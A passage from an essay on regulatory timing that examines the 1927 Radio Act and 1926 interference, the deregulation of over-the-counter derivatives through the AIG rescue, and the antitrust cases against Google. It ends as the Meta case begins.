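The physical cause was also simple. Two transmitters too close in both frequency and distance interfere with each other, and engineers could state how much separation they needed. The commission settled on ten kilocycles (now called kilohertz). Sparking electrical equipment also caused some noise, and Atchison, Kansas, passed an ordinance against it in 1923. The media historian Bill Kirkpatrick describes the ordinance in *Regulation Before Regulation* (2011) and treats such town rules as a real alternative to federal control, one that the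 courts ended by ruling that all radio was interstate commerce. But the sudden worsening of reception after July 1926 had one source, and everybody knew when it began.

The harm also stopped when its cause did. The commission expected the 129 stray stations to be back in place within a week or ten days, and listeners would then hear what they had heard before. In the terms of the earlier model, L was small, because a spoiled evening of music does no lasting damage. The investment was harder to undo. Nearly 200 owners had built stations during the gap, and the commission could not make room for them without taking time or power from others. Collingridge's dilemma had developed, on a small scale, in only seven months.

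### What had failed?

The Supreme Court explained the Act by scarcity, reasoning that more people want frequencies than can have them, so somebody has to choose who gets one. In a 1959 article, the economist Ronald Coase answered that nearly everything people buy is scarce. If one person tried to grow wheat on a field while another parked cars there, the result would be as bad as two stations broadcasting on one frequency. The usual solution is to give the field an owner, who can use it or sell it. Coase thought the government should define rights to frequencies and auction them. On this view, radio was a common resource that lacked owners, and Congress had reasoned badly.

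Thomas Hazlett, a former chief economist of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which replaced the radio commission in 1934, accepts Coase's remedy but rejects his account of the history. In *Herbert Hoover's Radio Malware Turns 90*, he argues that broadcasting already had a working system of property rights. The Commerce Department had enforced a first-come rule, under which a station kept the frequency it had started on, and radio had flourished. Order collapsed when the government stopped enforcing the rule.

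The courts had also begun to put something in its place. In November 1926 an Illinois state court heard a complaint by the *Chicago Tribune*, which owned a station, against a rival called Oak Leaves that had moved to a nearby frequency. The judge applied the principle of homesteading to the air, ordering Oak Leaves to stay at least 50 kilocycles away because the *Tribune* had been there first. *The Courts Aid in the Radio Tangle* (1927), published in the magazine *Radio Broadcast*, reported that various other decisions were going the same way.

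Hazlett suspects that Hoover let the disorder happen to push Congress into acting. A Hoover Institution review of Hazlett's work quotes Hoover's memoirs, in which he complained that the "very success" of the voluntary system had made it hard to get a law passed. Licensing also protected established broadcasters from newcomers and gave politicians some influence over what went on the air.

This account has weak points. The first-come rule that the department enforced had no basis in the 1912 Act, as the Attorney General had said in 1912 and the judge in the Zenith case confirmed. Hazlett's side emphasises Hoover's failure to appeal that ruling, but it ended a criminal prosecution in the defendants' favour, and American prosecutors can seldom appeal an acquittal. Hoover could have brought another test case, or kept assigning frequencies and relied on goodwill. His decision to do neither does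 look odd, since he thought the airwaves needed order.

The dates also suggest that Congress was not reacting to Oak Leaves. Both chambers had passed bills by July 1926. That month they also drew up a resolution requiring every licence-holder to give up any claim to own a wavelength, although Coolidge did not sign it until December. The resolution does, however, support Hazlett's larger argument. Congress had considered and rejected private ownership of the airwaves months before the Illinois judge recognised anything like it, so Coase was wrong to attribute the law to confusion.

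*Radio Regulation Revisited* (Moss and Fein 2003) traces Congress's refusal to allow a market in frequencies to a fear, expressed in the debates, that a few owners would come to control political speech. Representative Luther Johnson pointed out that if a trust bought every newspaper, somebody could start new ones, but if it bought the limited number of broadcasting stations, nobody could. Senator James Couzens worried that a single company might buy up Chicago's stations. Congress also barred foreigners from holding licences, which established stations had no reason to want because it reduced the number of people who could buy them out. Moss and Fein compare a market in frequencies to a market in votes, which would solve the problem of scarcity but ruin the election.

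They admit that speeches cannot prove motives and that self-interest may have played a part. Their account explains the refusal to allow ownership better than Hazlett's does, but his better explains who did well afterwards. By Hazlett's count, about 200 stations soon went off the air, most of them non-profit stations whose owners included labour unions, universities and city governments. The commission regarded those with a point of view as "propaganda stations", which worked against any aim Congress had of encouraging many voices.

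The two sides are partly talking about different failures. Interference had already happened, while a monopoly of opinion was only a forecast. When Couzens raised the possibility of a monopoly, the Commerce Department's lawyer told him that there was no evidence of one yet. The interference therefore gave Congress the occasion to act against a danger that nobody had yet seen. The identification version of the waiting rule permits this, but it means that the feared monopoly, rather than the interference, shaped the remedy.

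### A remedy that outlasted the noise

Any of several remedies would have ended the interference. Congress could have given Hoover the powers he thought he had, left the courts to protect whichever station had used a frequency first, or sold the frequencies, as Coase later proposed. The interference was equally good evidence for all three. It showed that two stations in the same town should not share a frequency, but not who should have the frequency, for how long, or at what price.

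Congress intended the commission to hold its licensing power for one year, but renewed that power annually and in 1934 carried the Act's main features into the law that created the FCC. When Coase explained to the FCC the idea of auctioning licenses, the first question he got was whether this was all a big joke. In 1977 a commissioner proposed auctions again, and two colleagues gave the idea the same chance as the Easter Bunny in a horse race. The FCC held its first auction in 1994, sixty-seven years after the Radio Act.

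Hazlett argues that regulation delayed new technologies. Edwin Armstrong, the inventor of FM radio, applied for spectrum in the mid-1930s, and the FCC was slow to grant it. In 1945 the FCC moved FM to another band, which made existing FM transmitters and receivers useless. It was also late to license mobile telephones, which a later section covers. Hazlett writes as an advocate and has worked as a consultant to a bidder, and a property system would have had its own problems, including the concentration that Couzens feared. Still, a provision drafted to settle a dispute between the House and Senate governed the airwaves for most of a century.

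### Limits before the signal

The FCC now sets limits before the first transmitter goes on, instead of opening a band and waiting for interference. It limits power and how much energy may leak into neighbouring frequencies, and it often leaves a gap between services. These rules are based on forecasts. Disputes about interference therefore come earlier, and much depends on who bears the burden of proof. The dispute over 5G mobile service and aircraft altimeters in 2021 and 2022 shows how badly this can go even when everybody accepts the principle of setting limits in advance.

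A radio altimeter measures an aircraft's height by bouncing a signal off the ground. Pilots and automatic landing systems depend on it in fog. American altimeters work between 4.2 and 4.4 gigahertz. For decades, nearby frequencies carried faint satellite signals, so manufacturers had little reason to build receivers that could shut out strong ones. In February 2020 the FCC voted to open the band from 3.7 to 3.98 gigahertz to mobile service, with power limits and a gap of 220 megahertz below the altimeter band. Aviation researchers had submitted tests suggesting that the new signals could interfere with altimeters, but the FCC found that they had not shown that harmful interference was likely under reasonable conditions. It left further study to the industry.

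So aviation had to prove its case before the rules were final. In October 2020, after the rules were in place, RTCA, a body that develops technical standards for aviation, published a much fuller study that found a major risk to aircraft of all kinds. The auction went ahead two months later, and mobile companies bid about $81 billion.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does not let an airline rely on a piece of equipment until somebody has shown that it is safe. In December 2021, shortly before the new 5G service was due to start, the FAA prohibited landings that depended on altimeters in poor visibility wherever it judged that 5G signals might interfere. Makers and airlines then had to prove that each model of altimeter would work despite the signals. AT&T and Verizon, which had paid for most of the licences, had already delayed their launch by a month. They delayed it two more weeks,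 and when they started the service in January 2022 they left transmitters near many airports switched off. Several foreign airlines cancelled flights anyway.

The FAA cleared most of the American fleet within days. Airlines fitted filters or new altimeters to the rest over the next year and a half, and the mobile companies kept their voluntary limits until July 2023. The companies had pointed out all along that dozens of countries already ran 5G in similar frequencies without accidents. The FAA replied that some of those countries used lower power or stricter limits around airports. In early 2023, the FAA still had about a hundred reports of altimeter trouble near 5G transmitters in which it could not rule out interference, but none had led to an accident.

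Each agency's position was reasonable by its own standard. A mobile company that has to prove its signals won't interfere with any altimeter in service may never get to build its network, while an airline cannot wait for a crash to find out whether they do. But the two tests were applied to the same signals at different times, and the stricter one came after the government had sold the spectrum. Testing the altimeters model by model before the auction would have cost very little compared with the $81 billion it raised. In July 2025 Congress told the FCC to auction at least another 100 megahertz, this time from the gap between the spectrum already sold and the band the altimeters use.

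## A failure that stayed hidden: over-the-counter derivatives, 1993 to 2010

Anyone with a receiver could hear American radio failing in 1926, whereas the trouble in the market for privately traded derivatives lay in contracts that only the firms on either side had seen. Officials had some good reasons to want evidence before regulating this market, since it was useful and the law around it was muddled. But much of the evidence was in the files of the firms they proposed to leave alone, and it came out in September 2008, when the US government had to rescue one of the world's largest insurers.

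### Swaps and who owes what

A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or the price of wheat. Some derivatives have standard terms and trade on exchanges. Others, called over-the-counter (OTC) derivatives, are private contracts between two parties.

In an interest-rate swap, the most common type, a company that has borrowed at a variable rate agrees to pay a bank a fixed rate and receive a variable one. If rates rise, the bank's payments cover the extra interest on the loan. The two sides calculate their payments on an agreed sum, the notional amount, which never changes hands. Notional amounts are the usual measure of the market's size, although they greatly overstate the money at risk. In 1997 the General Accounting Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, put the market value of OTC contracts at about 3 per cent of the notional total.

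A credit default swap works like insurance on a debt. In *Credit Default Swaps and the Credit Crisis* (2009), René Stulz, a finance economist at Ohio State University, gives the example of an investor who holds Ford's bonds and pays a regular fee to a seller of protection, who makes up the loss if Ford defaults. Unlike the buyer of a house policy, the buyer of a swap need not own the thing insured. In May 2009 the swaps on Ford Motor Company had a notional value of $36 billion, though its car business had owed only $25.8 billion a few months earlier. A swap seller is also more likely than a home insurer to face many claims at once, because companies and mortgages tend to default together in a recession, while houses seldom all burn in the same year.

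A seller's debt can also jump in a day. Suppose the market sees a 20 per cent chance that a firm will default and expects its bonds then to be worth 40 cents on the dollar. Protection on $10 million of its debt is worth about $1.2 million. If the firm does default, the seller owes $6 million. (Stulz prints $0.8 million for the first figure, which does not follow from his terms.)

These contracts also form chains. In another of Stulz's examples, a hedge fund (a lightly regulated investment fund for wealthy clients and institutions) expects a certain bank to fail and buys $10 million of protection from a dealer, Natixis. Natixis does not want the risk, so it buys the same protection from UBS, which buys it from Goldman Sachs, which buys it from a second hedge fund. One bet has produced four contracts with a total notional value of $40 million. Each firm can see only the contracts it has signed,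 so the first fund, which deals only with Natixis, will never learn who finally bears the risk, and nobody can see the whole chain.

On an exchange, a clearing house stands between every buyer and seller. It takes a deposit, called margin, from both, asks for more as prices move, and knows everyone's position. Parties trading over the counter could ask each other for collateral, but according to an industry survey, only 30 per cent of derivatives contracts had collateral terms in 2003, and 63 per cent in 2007. The firms' own records were also poor. In 2004 they took an average of 25 days to confirm a credit derivative, and after JPMorgan Chase bought the investment bank Bear Stearns in 2008, it found a large number of swaps that had never been confirmed.

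A firm that sells protection has little reason to consider the losses its collapse would cause other firms along the chain, and those firms know too little to charge it for the risk. So the market had two classic failures, spillover harm and hidden information, long before anyone lost much money.

### An exemption and a warning

American law required futures, the standard contracts for buying or selling at a later date, to trade on regulated exchanges. If a court decided that a swap was a future, the swap might be illegal and unenforceable. In 1992 Congress let the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, grant exemptions, and in January 1993 the CFTC exempted swaps. To qualify, the parties had to be institutions or wealthy individuals, they could not use standardised terms, they had to take each other's creditworthiness into account, and they could not trade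 on anything like an exchange. The rules against fraud and manipulation still applied.

These conditions made sense as a way of telling swaps from futures. But a swap that went through a clearing house lost its exemption, which ruled out the one arrangement that would have put exposures on record. The CFTC studied the market that year and saw no need for fundamental change.

The GAO disagreed. Bowsher (1994), the head of the agency, summarised its findings for a House subcommittee in *Financial Derivatives*. Fifteen dealers did much of the OTC business in the United States and dealt extensively with one another. If one failed suddenly, it could endanger the others, including federally insured banks, and the government might have to pay for a bailout. Bowsher also pointed out that insurance companies' derivatives affiliates faced limited state regulation and "no federal oversight", although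 insurers' derivatives business had doubled between 1990 and 1992. He asked Congress to put every major dealer under federal supervision.

The GAO's follow-up record for *Financial Derivatives* (1994) explains why Congress did not follow this recommendation. Six securities firms had set up a voluntary scheme, which did not include the insurers, and "in the absence of any major market catastrophe" the matter had lost its urgency. This is the harm version of the waiting rule, with a catastrophe as the harm. The GAO had also urged regulators to keep a central record of dealers' largest exposures. The agencies replied that they already shared information informally when they needed it, and that a central record would be unnecessarily expensive.

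### Brooksley Born's questions

By 1998 the market had a notional value of about $80 trillion, and its users now included some who understood derivatives poorly. Orange County, California, had gone bankrupt after derivatives losses, and the investment bank Merrill Lynch had agreed to pay the county $400 million. The GAO had counted 360 substantial losses by users of derivatives, and more than half reportedly involved complaints about how dealers had sold the products.

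On 7 May 1998 the CFTC, which Brooksley Born had chaired since 1996, published *Over-the-Counter Derivatives* (1998), a concept release, which is a list of questions that an agency puts to the public before it proposes anything. The CFTC asked whether the 1993 conditions still suited the market, and whether dealers should have to register, hold capital, keep records or report to the government. It also asked about loosening some rules, for example by letting swaps use clearing houses. The release did not change the legal status of any contract, and any new restriction would need another round of comment and would apply only to future trades.

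The same day, Treasury Secretary Robert Rubin, Alan Greenspan of the Federal Reserve and Arthur Levitt of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, announced "grave concerns". The dispute had begun earlier, and *How Clinton Team Thwarted Effort to Regulate Derivatives*, by the watchdog group POGO, draws on released White House papers about a meeting the month before. In June the three men asked Congress to suspend the CFTC's power to write rules for swaps while the President's Working Group on Financial Markets, made up of the heads of their agencies and the CFTC, studied the question.

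Their legal argument was serious. The CFTC could regulate swaps only if some of them were futures. But the law banned futures on most individual securities, and the CFTC had no power to exempt those. If Born was right about her jurisdiction, swaps tied to shares or company debt, including credit derivatives, might be void. Hawke, a Treasury under secretary, told a House committee that for ten years everyone had avoided trouble by leaving open whether any swaps were futures. A document that asked how the CFTC should regulate swaps implied that some were. He added that this worried even people who wanted more regulation. He was probably right, since a party losing money on a swap would have had reason to challenge the contract in court.

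The economic argument against regulation was that it could drive business abroad permanently. Summers, in *Treasury Deputy Secretary Lawrence H. Summers Testimony Before the Senate Committee*, warned that business was already starting to move, and that small differences in regulation had sometimes fixed the location of a financial market for decades. London's market in dollar deposits was one example. In Pindyck's terms, Summers was treating the cost of regulation as irreversible. The evidence was limited, but the swaps industry's trade association had testified that much American business went offshore when the CFTC considered acting in the 1980s.

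Summers then argued that regulation of financial instruments had two purposes, protecting small investors from dishonest traders and preventing price manipulation, and that neither seemed to apply to swaps. The parties were mostly large institutions, and nobody could corner the supply of interest rates as a speculator might corner wheat. He saw no clear evidence of a need for more regulation, and said that "proponents of such regulation must bear the burden of demonstrating that need".

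The list left out the danger Bowsher had raised, that one dealer's failure could spread to the rest. Summers did say that the effect of derivatives on a sudden market decline deserved study, but the absence of cheated pensioners and cornered markets was not evidence about that effect. An official can ask for proof of market failure in good faith and still look for the wrong kind of failure.

Born replied in July in *Testimony of Brooksley Born* (Born, 1998). She told the House that her staff had looked for signs of disruption and found none, and that she did not believe a few questions could dislocate a multi-trillion-dollar market. In March Rubin had declined on the Working Group's behalf to study dealers' sales practices, because each agency would "continue to decide its appropriate role". Two months later he objected when one agency did decide its own role. Born also quoted Greenspan,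 who had said on the day of the joint statement that losses had been small because times were good, and that nobody would know "how vulnerable that whole structure is until we have it really tested", which he expected to happen eventually.

### The rescue of Long-Term Capital Management

A smaller test came within five months, from the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM). Banks had lent to it on unusually easy terms because its partners were so highly regarded. It had started 1998 with less than $5 billion of its own capital, but it had borrowed about $125 billion and held derivatives with a notional value of about $1.25 trillion, or more than $250 of contracts for each dollar of capital. After Russia defaulted on its debt in August, markets moved against the fund, and by late September it was about to fail. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York encouraged its main creditors to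 put in more than $3.6 billion to keep it going.

*The Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management L.P.*, a speech Born gave that October, described what regulators had known about the fund (Born 1998). The CFTC had complete reports of LTCM's futures, because its rules required traders to report large positions. No federal agency had any report of LTCM's private contracts. The fund's lenders, who had the strongest reason to check, apparently did not know how much it had borrowed from other lenders. Born put the notional amount of its derivatives at 1,000 times its capital, which probably reflects how little capital was left by then. In May she had taken no view on whether the rules should change, but she now said that the market clearly needed more transparency.

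Congress passed the moratorium anyway. In October, within weeks of the rescue, it barred the CFTC from writing new rules for swaps until the following spring. *Regulatory Responses to Risks in the OTC Derivatives Market* (Born 1998), a speech given after the moratorium, answered the argument that regulation would drive business abroad by calling for countries to adopt similar rules together. No major country had yet regulated these markets, so the United States had no foreign rules to match. Born left the CFTC in 1999.

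### Congress settles the question

The Working Group's two 1999 reports point in different directions. The first, in April, dealt with hedge funds. It recommended new disclosure rules because the failure of one large speculator using borrowed money could disrupt markets widely. It also observed that the trading desks of big banks followed the same strategies, and warned that "even painful lessons recede from memory with time". A bill requiring the largest hedge funds to report quarterly to the Federal Reserve did not pass.

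The President's Working Group on Financial Markets published *Over-the-Counter Derivatives Markets* (1999) in November, signed by Summers, by then Treasury Secretary, Greenspan, Levitt and Born's successor, William Rainer. *The Commodity Futures Modernization Act of 2000* (Jickling, 2003), an analysis for Congress, sets out the recommendations. The group recommended excluding swaps between large institutions from futures law, because small investors did not take part and nobody had seen anyone manipulate interest or exchange rates through swaps in twenty years. It wanted new trading systems to grow "unburdened by a new anticipatory statutory structure". It did, however, want some oversight of swap clearing houses and financial disclosure by unregulated dealers.

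Congress followed most of this advice in December 2000. The Commodity Futures Modernization Act excluded financial swaps between eligible parties from the CFTC's control and protected them from state gambling laws. It permitted clearing houses, an improvement on the 1993 exemption, but did not require unregulated dealers to disclose anything. Rubin, who had left office by then, later told the FCIC that he had personally agreed with Born but that opposition from the financial industry was insurmountable. He was speaking in hindsight and had a reputation to protect, but if he was right, better evidence might not have changed the result.

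The 2000 Act made it harder to regulate the market later, though it is often described as a decision to leave the market alone until somebody proved a need for rules. Under the 1993 exemption, the CFTC could tighten the conditions if the market changed, as the Working Group had assured Congress in 1994. The Act removed that power, which only another Act of Congress could restore, and so gave up much of the option value of waiting.

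Congress was also making a forecast, because it fixed the treatment of credit default swaps using the good record of interest-rate swaps, which carry much smaller risks of a sudden loss. The market in credit default swaps grew from about $180 billion in 1998, a tiny part of the OTC derivatives market, to a notional value of $6 trillion at the end of 2004 and $57 trillion in June 2008. The notional total for all OTC derivatives reached $672.6 trillion that month, or a market value of about $20 trillion by the GAO's old rule of thumb.

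### AIG

AIG Financial Products, an affiliate of the insurer American International Group (AIG), was the kind of business that Bowsher had warned about in 1994. It sold protection on securities made from pools of loans, many of them mortgages. Banks divided the claims on each pool into layers. The bottom layers took the first losses, so the top layer seemed almost safe, and rating agencies gave it their highest grade, AAA. Past data from one agency, Moody's, suggested that fewer than one AAA company in a thousand would default within five years. AIG collected fees for insuring the top layers and, unlike a dealer, does not seem to have passed the risk on.

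At its peak in 2007 this credit business had a notional value of $527 billion. Most of it was protection sold to European banks, which could then meet their capital requirements with less capital of their own. The dangerous part was the $79 billion tied to mortgage-related securities. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that AIG's senior managers did not know the terms or the risks of these contracts, which required AIG to hand over collateral when the insured securities fell in price or when its own credit rating fell, even if no one had defaulted.

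House prices then fell nationwide, which had seemed almost impossible based on past data. By August 2008 AIG had paper losses of $26.2 billion on its swaps and had posted $16.5 billion of collateral. The investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy on 15 September. The rating agencies downgraded AIG, and the next day it owed another $14.5 billion in collateral that it did not have. The government's rescue of AIG grew to more than $180 billion. According to *Testimony of Chairman Gary Gensler Before the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission* (Gensler, 2010), $60 billion of the first $90 billion went straight through AIG to other financial firms. The government eventually recovered its money with a profit, so these figures are the amounts it put at risk, not taxpayer losses.

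Summers had worried in 1998 about losing derivatives business to London. AIG Financial Products did its trading there, but the United States still paid for the rescue.

### What nobody could look up

In 1998 Summers asked for evidence of a need to regulate. The obvious sources were the records and reports that Born had asked about in the concept release, but regulators could not require most of them without the rules that the evidence was supposed to justify. The GAO's central record of exposures would have helped, but the agencies had rejected it as too expensive, so the government learned very little in the ten years it waited.

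The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, began publishing figures on credit default swaps only at the end of 2004, and these came from surveys. Data on swaps tied to subprime mortgages became available only in late 2008, after the damage was done. A month before Lehman failed, the New York Fed was still trying to learn what exposures Lehman's more than 900,000 derivatives contracts created.

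Opacity also made the panic worse. When Lehman collapsed, estimates of the protection that investors had bought on its debt ran from $72 billion to $400 billion. The $72 billion on the main registry settled smoothly, and only $5.2 billion changed hands after firms subtracted what they were owed from what they owed. Lenders who could not tell whether a bank was about to lose billions had good reason to stop lending to it, even if its actual losses would be small.

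The market was so opaque that nobody could prove it was failing before 2008, but better records alone might not have led officials to act. The CFTC had full reports of LTCM's futures and did not foresee its collapse. AIG's swap business had a federal supervisor of sorts, the Office of Thrift Supervision, which, as Stulz says, could reasonably have thought that insuring AAA securities carried little risk.

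### Two readings of a near miss

LTCM was a near miss that could be read accurately in two ways. Born's reading was that the most sophisticated lenders in the world had failed to protect themselves, and that it took a central bank to assemble a rescue. The other reading was that private creditors had resolved a private failure without public money, as the market's defenders would have predicted.

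Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose an observer in late 1998 thinks the financial system is equally likely to be sturdy or fragile. In a sturdy system, a fund has a 20 per cent chance of getting into this sort of trouble in a given decade, and a private rescue then succeeds 90 per cent of the time. In a fragile system, the chance of trouble is 50 per cent and a rescue succeeds 60 per cent of the time. If the observer counts only the successful rescue as evidence, the probability that the system is sturdy rises from 50 to 60 per cent. If the observer also counts the fund's trouble, the probability falls from 50 to 37.5 per cent (0.18 divided by 0.48). People who disagree about a near miss often disagree about whether to count the trouble, the rescue or both as evidence.

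The reassuring reading also holds only if the next rescue is like LTCM's, whose creditors had to find $3.6 billion and could afford it. AIG needed about fifty times as much, in a week when the firms that might have helped were short of money themselves.

Jickling gave the clearest version of the reassuring reading in 2003. He listed the 1987 stock market crash, the LTCM rescue and the 2001 bankruptcy of Enron, a large unregulated dealer in energy derivatives, and concluded that the American financial system had proved "very robust and resilient". He added that similar events would come, and asked whether regulators had enough information to spot them. He also noted that when Enron fell, Wall Street analysts and bond raters had no clear picture of its finances.

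The successful rescue of LTCM probably mattered more because it removed the pressure to legislate than because it convinced officials in Washington that private rescue works. Rubin, Greenspan and Levitt had wanted the moratorium since June 1998, before the fund got into trouble, and the April 1999 report took the danger seriously. After the rescue the markets calmed down and the proposals for disclosure failed, whereas radio listeners in 1926 had seven months of noise, and Congress acted.

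### Did derivatives cause the crisis?

Stulz thinks they did not. The credit default swap market worked fairly well for at least the first year of the crisis, and it handled Lehman's default without trouble. Bear Stearns and Lehman failed because investors doubted that their assets covered their debts. Even AIG lost more on its own investments, $32 billion by his figures, than its paper losses on swaps. It could have lost the same money by borrowing to buy the mortgage securities outright. If AIG had collapsed, defaulting on its ordinary debts during a run on money markets might have done more damage than defaulting on its swaps.

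This argument is persuasive about Bear Stearns and Lehman but less so about AIG. AIG's investments lost more, but the swaps required it to find $14.5 billion in cash at once, and a company usually fails when it cannot pay. Gensler, who chaired the CFTC in 2010, argued that the swaps had also contributed to the housing boom, since investors bought mortgage securities more readily when a highly rated insurer stood behind them. Credit default swaps and mortgage securities did grow together after 2004, as he pointed out, but two markets can grow together for other reasons, and Gensler's agency was about to receive large new powers over swaps. He had also been a Treasury official in the late 1990s, and he admitted that "we should have done more at that time".

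A majority of the inquiry commission found that derivatives had magnified the losses. Three dissenters, in Hennessey (2011), *Dissenting Statement*, objected to single-cause explanations. They listed unregulated OTC derivatives among the causes people had suggested to them, along with housing policy, foreign capital and greed.

The majority report of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that regulators had "ample power in many arenas" and chose not to use it, which complicates the case for blaming the 2000 Act. The SEC could have required the investment banks to hold more capital, and the New York Fed could have restrained Citigroup. Where regulators lacked authority, they could have asked for it. Part of the trouble was therefore the outlook that Alvarez described at the Fed, which no statute would have cured by itself. The Commission gives the example of a photograph in which James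 Gilleran, head of the Office of Thrift Supervision, the agency responsible for AIG, posed with another regulator and three bankers as they attacked a stack of regulations with a chainsaw and pruning shears.

So Born's questions, even if they had led to rules, might not have prevented the crisis. The mortgage losses would still have occurred, and a regulator with the wrong outlook could have applied the rules badly. The case supports a narrower conclusion about waiting for proof of failure. When only the regulated firms hold the evidence, a lack of proof is almost no indication that the market is safe, so a government that intends to wait should first require those firms to report.

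Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act in July 2010, but regulators took years to put its rules on swaps into force. The Act required standardised swaps to go through clearing houses and trade on open platforms, with exceptions for ordinary companies hedging their business risks. These requirements would probably not have applied to AIG's contracts, which, as Stulz points out, were too specialised for a clearing house to take on. The new capital and margin requirements for dealers would have been more relevant to AIG, because it had sold protection without setting aside nearly enough money to pay the claims.

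The Act also required dealers to keep records and report to regulators. Stulz, who wanted to preserve the private market, largely accepted that idea. He wrote that regulators clearly understood dealers' exposures too poorly in 2008, and that they could have the information without it becoming public. The GAO had recommended much the same thing in 1994, when the market was less than a fiftieth of its 2008 size.

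## A failure that takes years to prove: online platforms

Unlike the swaps dealers of the 1990s, the leading online platforms did their business in public. By 2010 anybody could see that Google handled most searches in Europe and America and that Facebook was where people kept up with their friends. But size alone is not a market failure, so officials had to show that these firms were shutting rivals out rather than merely beating them. The European Commission's first big case against Google took almost fourteen years from the opening of proceedings to the final judgment. Two American cases that began in 2020 are still on appeal. The markets changed in the meantime, and people draw opposite conclusions from the delay.

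### Why these markets tip

A product has network effects when it becomes more useful as more people use it. A messaging app with only one user, for example, is useless. The effect can also occur between groups, as when shoppers go to the marketplace with the most sellers and sellers go to the one with the most shoppers.

Suppose 1,000 people are choosing between two messaging apps, and each gets a benefit worth 1p a month for every other person on the same app. App B is better designed, which is worth another £2 a month to each user. If 70 per cent of people are on app A, a newcomer gets £7 a month from joining A and only £5 from joining B (£3 from the people there and £2 from the design), so the newcomer joins the worse app. The two apps are worth the same to a newcomer when A's share is 60 per cent, so A keeps growing above that share and shrinks below it. Economists call this tipping.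 Past a certain point, the market settles on one firm and rivals can hardly enter.

Tipping becomes harder to reverse as the leader grows. When the two apps have equal shares, any advantage in design will win a new user, but when A has 90 per cent, its rival's advantage must be worth £8 a month to that user. This example quantifies Collingridge's dilemma and gives a reason to expect that a late remedy for a tipped market will cost more than an early one.

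The effect is weaker when people use several apps at once, or when the apps can exchange messages with each other. If they can exchange messages, everyone can reach everyone from either app, so the better design wins. Tipping isn't always bad, because one network that reaches everybody can serve people better than ten that don't connect. According to Compass Lexecon's *AI* (2026), a commentary from an economics consultancy, the worry is that a market may tip towards a firm for reasons other than the merits of its product, such as its control of a neighbouring service. Correcting that afterwards would be extremely difficult.

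Search engines depend less directly on having many users, since a person gains nothing immediate when others use the same engine. But engines use queries and clicks to rank their results, so the engine with the most users has the most data to learn from. It also earns the most from advertisers and can spend that money on becoming the default engine on people's devices.

### What an enforcer has to prove

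Competition law lets officials act against a dominant firm, but mostly after the fact. A case has four parts. The first is to define a market by working out which products customers would switch to. The usual test is whether customers would leave if a single seller raised its price by 5 or 10 per cent, which is hard to apply when the service is free. The second part is to show that the firm has power in that market, usually from a large and lasting share and from barriers that keep competitors out.

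Market power alone is lawful in both Europe and the United States, so the enforcer must also identify conduct that shuts rivals out by some means other than a better product. The firm can reply that the conduct has benefits. Someone must then devise a remedy that deals with the harm without doing more damage than it repairs. The firm can contest each part of the case and then appeal.

This is close to the proof version of the waiting rule. While the cases ran, few rules applied specifically to platforms, much as the Clinton White House had wanted for the early internet.

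### Google Shopping

From 2008 Google showed its own price-comparison results in a prominent box on the results page, while its ranking formulas pushed rival sites down. Foundem, a small British comparison site, complained to the European Commission in 2009, and the Commission opened proceedings in November 2010. It negotiated with Google until 2014 over voluntary changes to the page, gave up, and issued formal charges in April 2015. Its staff analysed about 1.7 billion search queries and found that even the best-placed rival appeared, on average, only on the fourth page of results, where hardly anybody looks.

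In June 2017 the Commission fined Google €2.42 billion and ordered it to treat rival services the same as its own. Google lost its first appeal in November 2021 and its last in September 2024. Foundem had already closed its comparison service in 2016.

The Commission left Google to work out how to comply. Google let rival comparison sites bid for places in the box, and many complained that the bidding used up their profits. In July 2026, sixteen years after opening the first case, the Commission applied a newer law and concluded in *Case DMA.100193* (2026) that Google was still ranking its own shopping service more favourably than similar ones.

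A second European case followed a similar course. In 2018 the Commission fined Google €4.34 billion for restrictions it placed on companies that made or sold Android phones. A lower court later reduced the fine to €4.125 billion. Xinhua's *EU fines Google 890 mln euros over search bias, Play Store restrictions* (2026) reports that the EU's highest court dismissed Google's final appeal in July 2026.

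### The American search case

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which shares competition enforcement with the Justice Department, investigated how Google ranked its own services and closed the inquiry in January 2013 without suing. In October 2020 the Justice Department and eleven states sued Google over a different practice, paying Apple, phone makers and browser companies to make it the default search engine on their products. Google spent $26.3 billion on these payments in 2021.

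The trial began in September 2023. On 5 August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had unlawfully maintained its monopoly in general search, where it had about 90 per cent of the market, and in the text advertisements shown with the results. He found that Google received nine times as many queries a day as all its rivals combined, and nineteen times as many on phones. The payments kept rivals out of places where they might have gathered enough queries to improve.

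The remedy took another thirteen months. The government wanted Google to sell its browser, Chrome, and to stop paying for default positions. On 2 September 2025 Mehta refused both requests, reasoning that Google had not used Chrome to break the law and that ending the payments would hurt the phone and browser makers who relied on them. He banned exclusive contracts and ordered Google to share some of its search data with rivals, and in December he limited default contracts to one year.

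He also thought that AI chatbots had changed the case. At the first trial nobody had described them as a near-term threat to search engines, but by the remedies hearing they were a central topic, and investors had put enormous sums into companies that might draw users away from Google. Mehta complained of having to "gaze into a crystal ball", since judges normally rule on what has already happened.

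Both sides appealed. In July 2026, the enforcers asked the appeal court in Washington to uphold the finding of monopoly but to stop Google sharing its advertising revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). In October, Google argued that "competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws", as quoted in MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026). Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that the two sides jointly asked for a hearing as early as 9 December 2026. They were still arguing before Mehta about how to carry out his order, and Google said the government's proposals went beyond it, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*. The default payments at issue were still lawful six years after the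 government sued.

### The case against Meta

Facebook, now called Meta, agreed to buy the photo-sharing app Instagram for $1 billion in 2012 and the messaging service WhatsApp for $19 billion in 2014. The FTC examined the Instagram purchase at the time and did not try to block it. Instagram then had thirteen employees and no revenue, so a case against the purchase would have depended on a forecast.

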